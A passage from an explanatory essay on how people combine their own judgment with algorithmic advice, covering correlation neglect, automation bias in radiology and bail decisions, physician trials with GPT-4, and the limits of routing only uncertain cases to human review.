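The average includes only half the effect of the festival, the one thing the manager knows better than the algorithm, and half of her error about ordinary demand. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because giving her own forecast more weight makes the result better in the festival week and worse in the ordinary week by exactly the same amount. She should start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for the festival.

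To do that, she has to know what the algorithm already includes. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong told participants which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, and this reduced prediction error by 25%. A third experiment also steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide when and how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%.

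These are large gains for such a simple change, but the bail judges already had much of the same information. They had been trained on the scoring system and could see a full list of its factors, and most still did worse than the algorithm. A judge can learn from the list that the score omits an out-of-state address, but not that the address hardly matters. The manager in the example, by contrast, knows exactly what the festival is worth.

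A related mistake is to count the same fact twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the value of AI advice depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows and how well the person combines the two. The paper calls ignoring the overlap between them *correlation neglect*. Suppose a defendant's long arrest record doubles the odds of misconduct, which raises the risk from 15% to 26%, and the score already reflects this. If the judge sees the score, then reads the arrest record and doubles the odds again, she arrives at 41% and may treat one reason to detain the defendant as two.

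### Accepting wrong advice

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and approve a proposal that they would have recognised as wrong without the machine. Researchers call this *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. The experiment asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

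| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the images when the suggestion was wrong. The answer was in the image, whereas someone reviewing a proposal with a missing condition may have to look for a fact that is not on the screen, so these figures could understate the problem.

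Some of the gap presumably exists because correct suggestions helped with the other images. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 healthcare professionals that used a baseline without AI and still found that wrong advice made people less accurate than they were on their own. The review adds that people defer more when a suggestion is harder to check, and that giving them the AI's reasons does not reliably help and can increase their trust in wrong answers. These effects weaken human review of the proposals that most need it.

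Judges may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can presumably deflect some of the blame. A judge with that incentive might follow a lenient recommendation even while doubting it.

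A person and a machine together will struggle to beat the machine alone if the person overrides or accepts its recommendations too often. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 experiment in which people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes two similar results in medicine. In a diagnosis trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model did not significantly help, although the model did better alone. In a trial of treatment decisions, access did help, but physicians with the model did no better than the model alone. Both trials used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, and reviewers would find it even harder to improve on a stronger model.

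People seem to add more when they have information that the machine lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, revised November 2025) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. That supports Meehl's example, in which the observer was useful because they knew about the man's broken leg, and a second opinion on how much he liked films would have been no use.

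One response is to send people only some of the cases. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied fact-checking and found that people respond too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrate their own evidence. The best policy in their study was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. With the confident cases automated, showing people the prediction in the others added almost nothing.

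This is a good policy for ordinary errors but is unreliable for missing conditions, because a system's confidence depends only on the conditions it encodes. If the formula puts the chance of a cinema trip at 90%, the case never reaches the observer who knows about the broken leg. The pneumonia patients with asthma would also have gone unreviewed, since the models rated them as low-risk. The doctors who recognised that error did so by looking at the rule, and might never have seen it if they had reviewed only the patients the model was unsure about.
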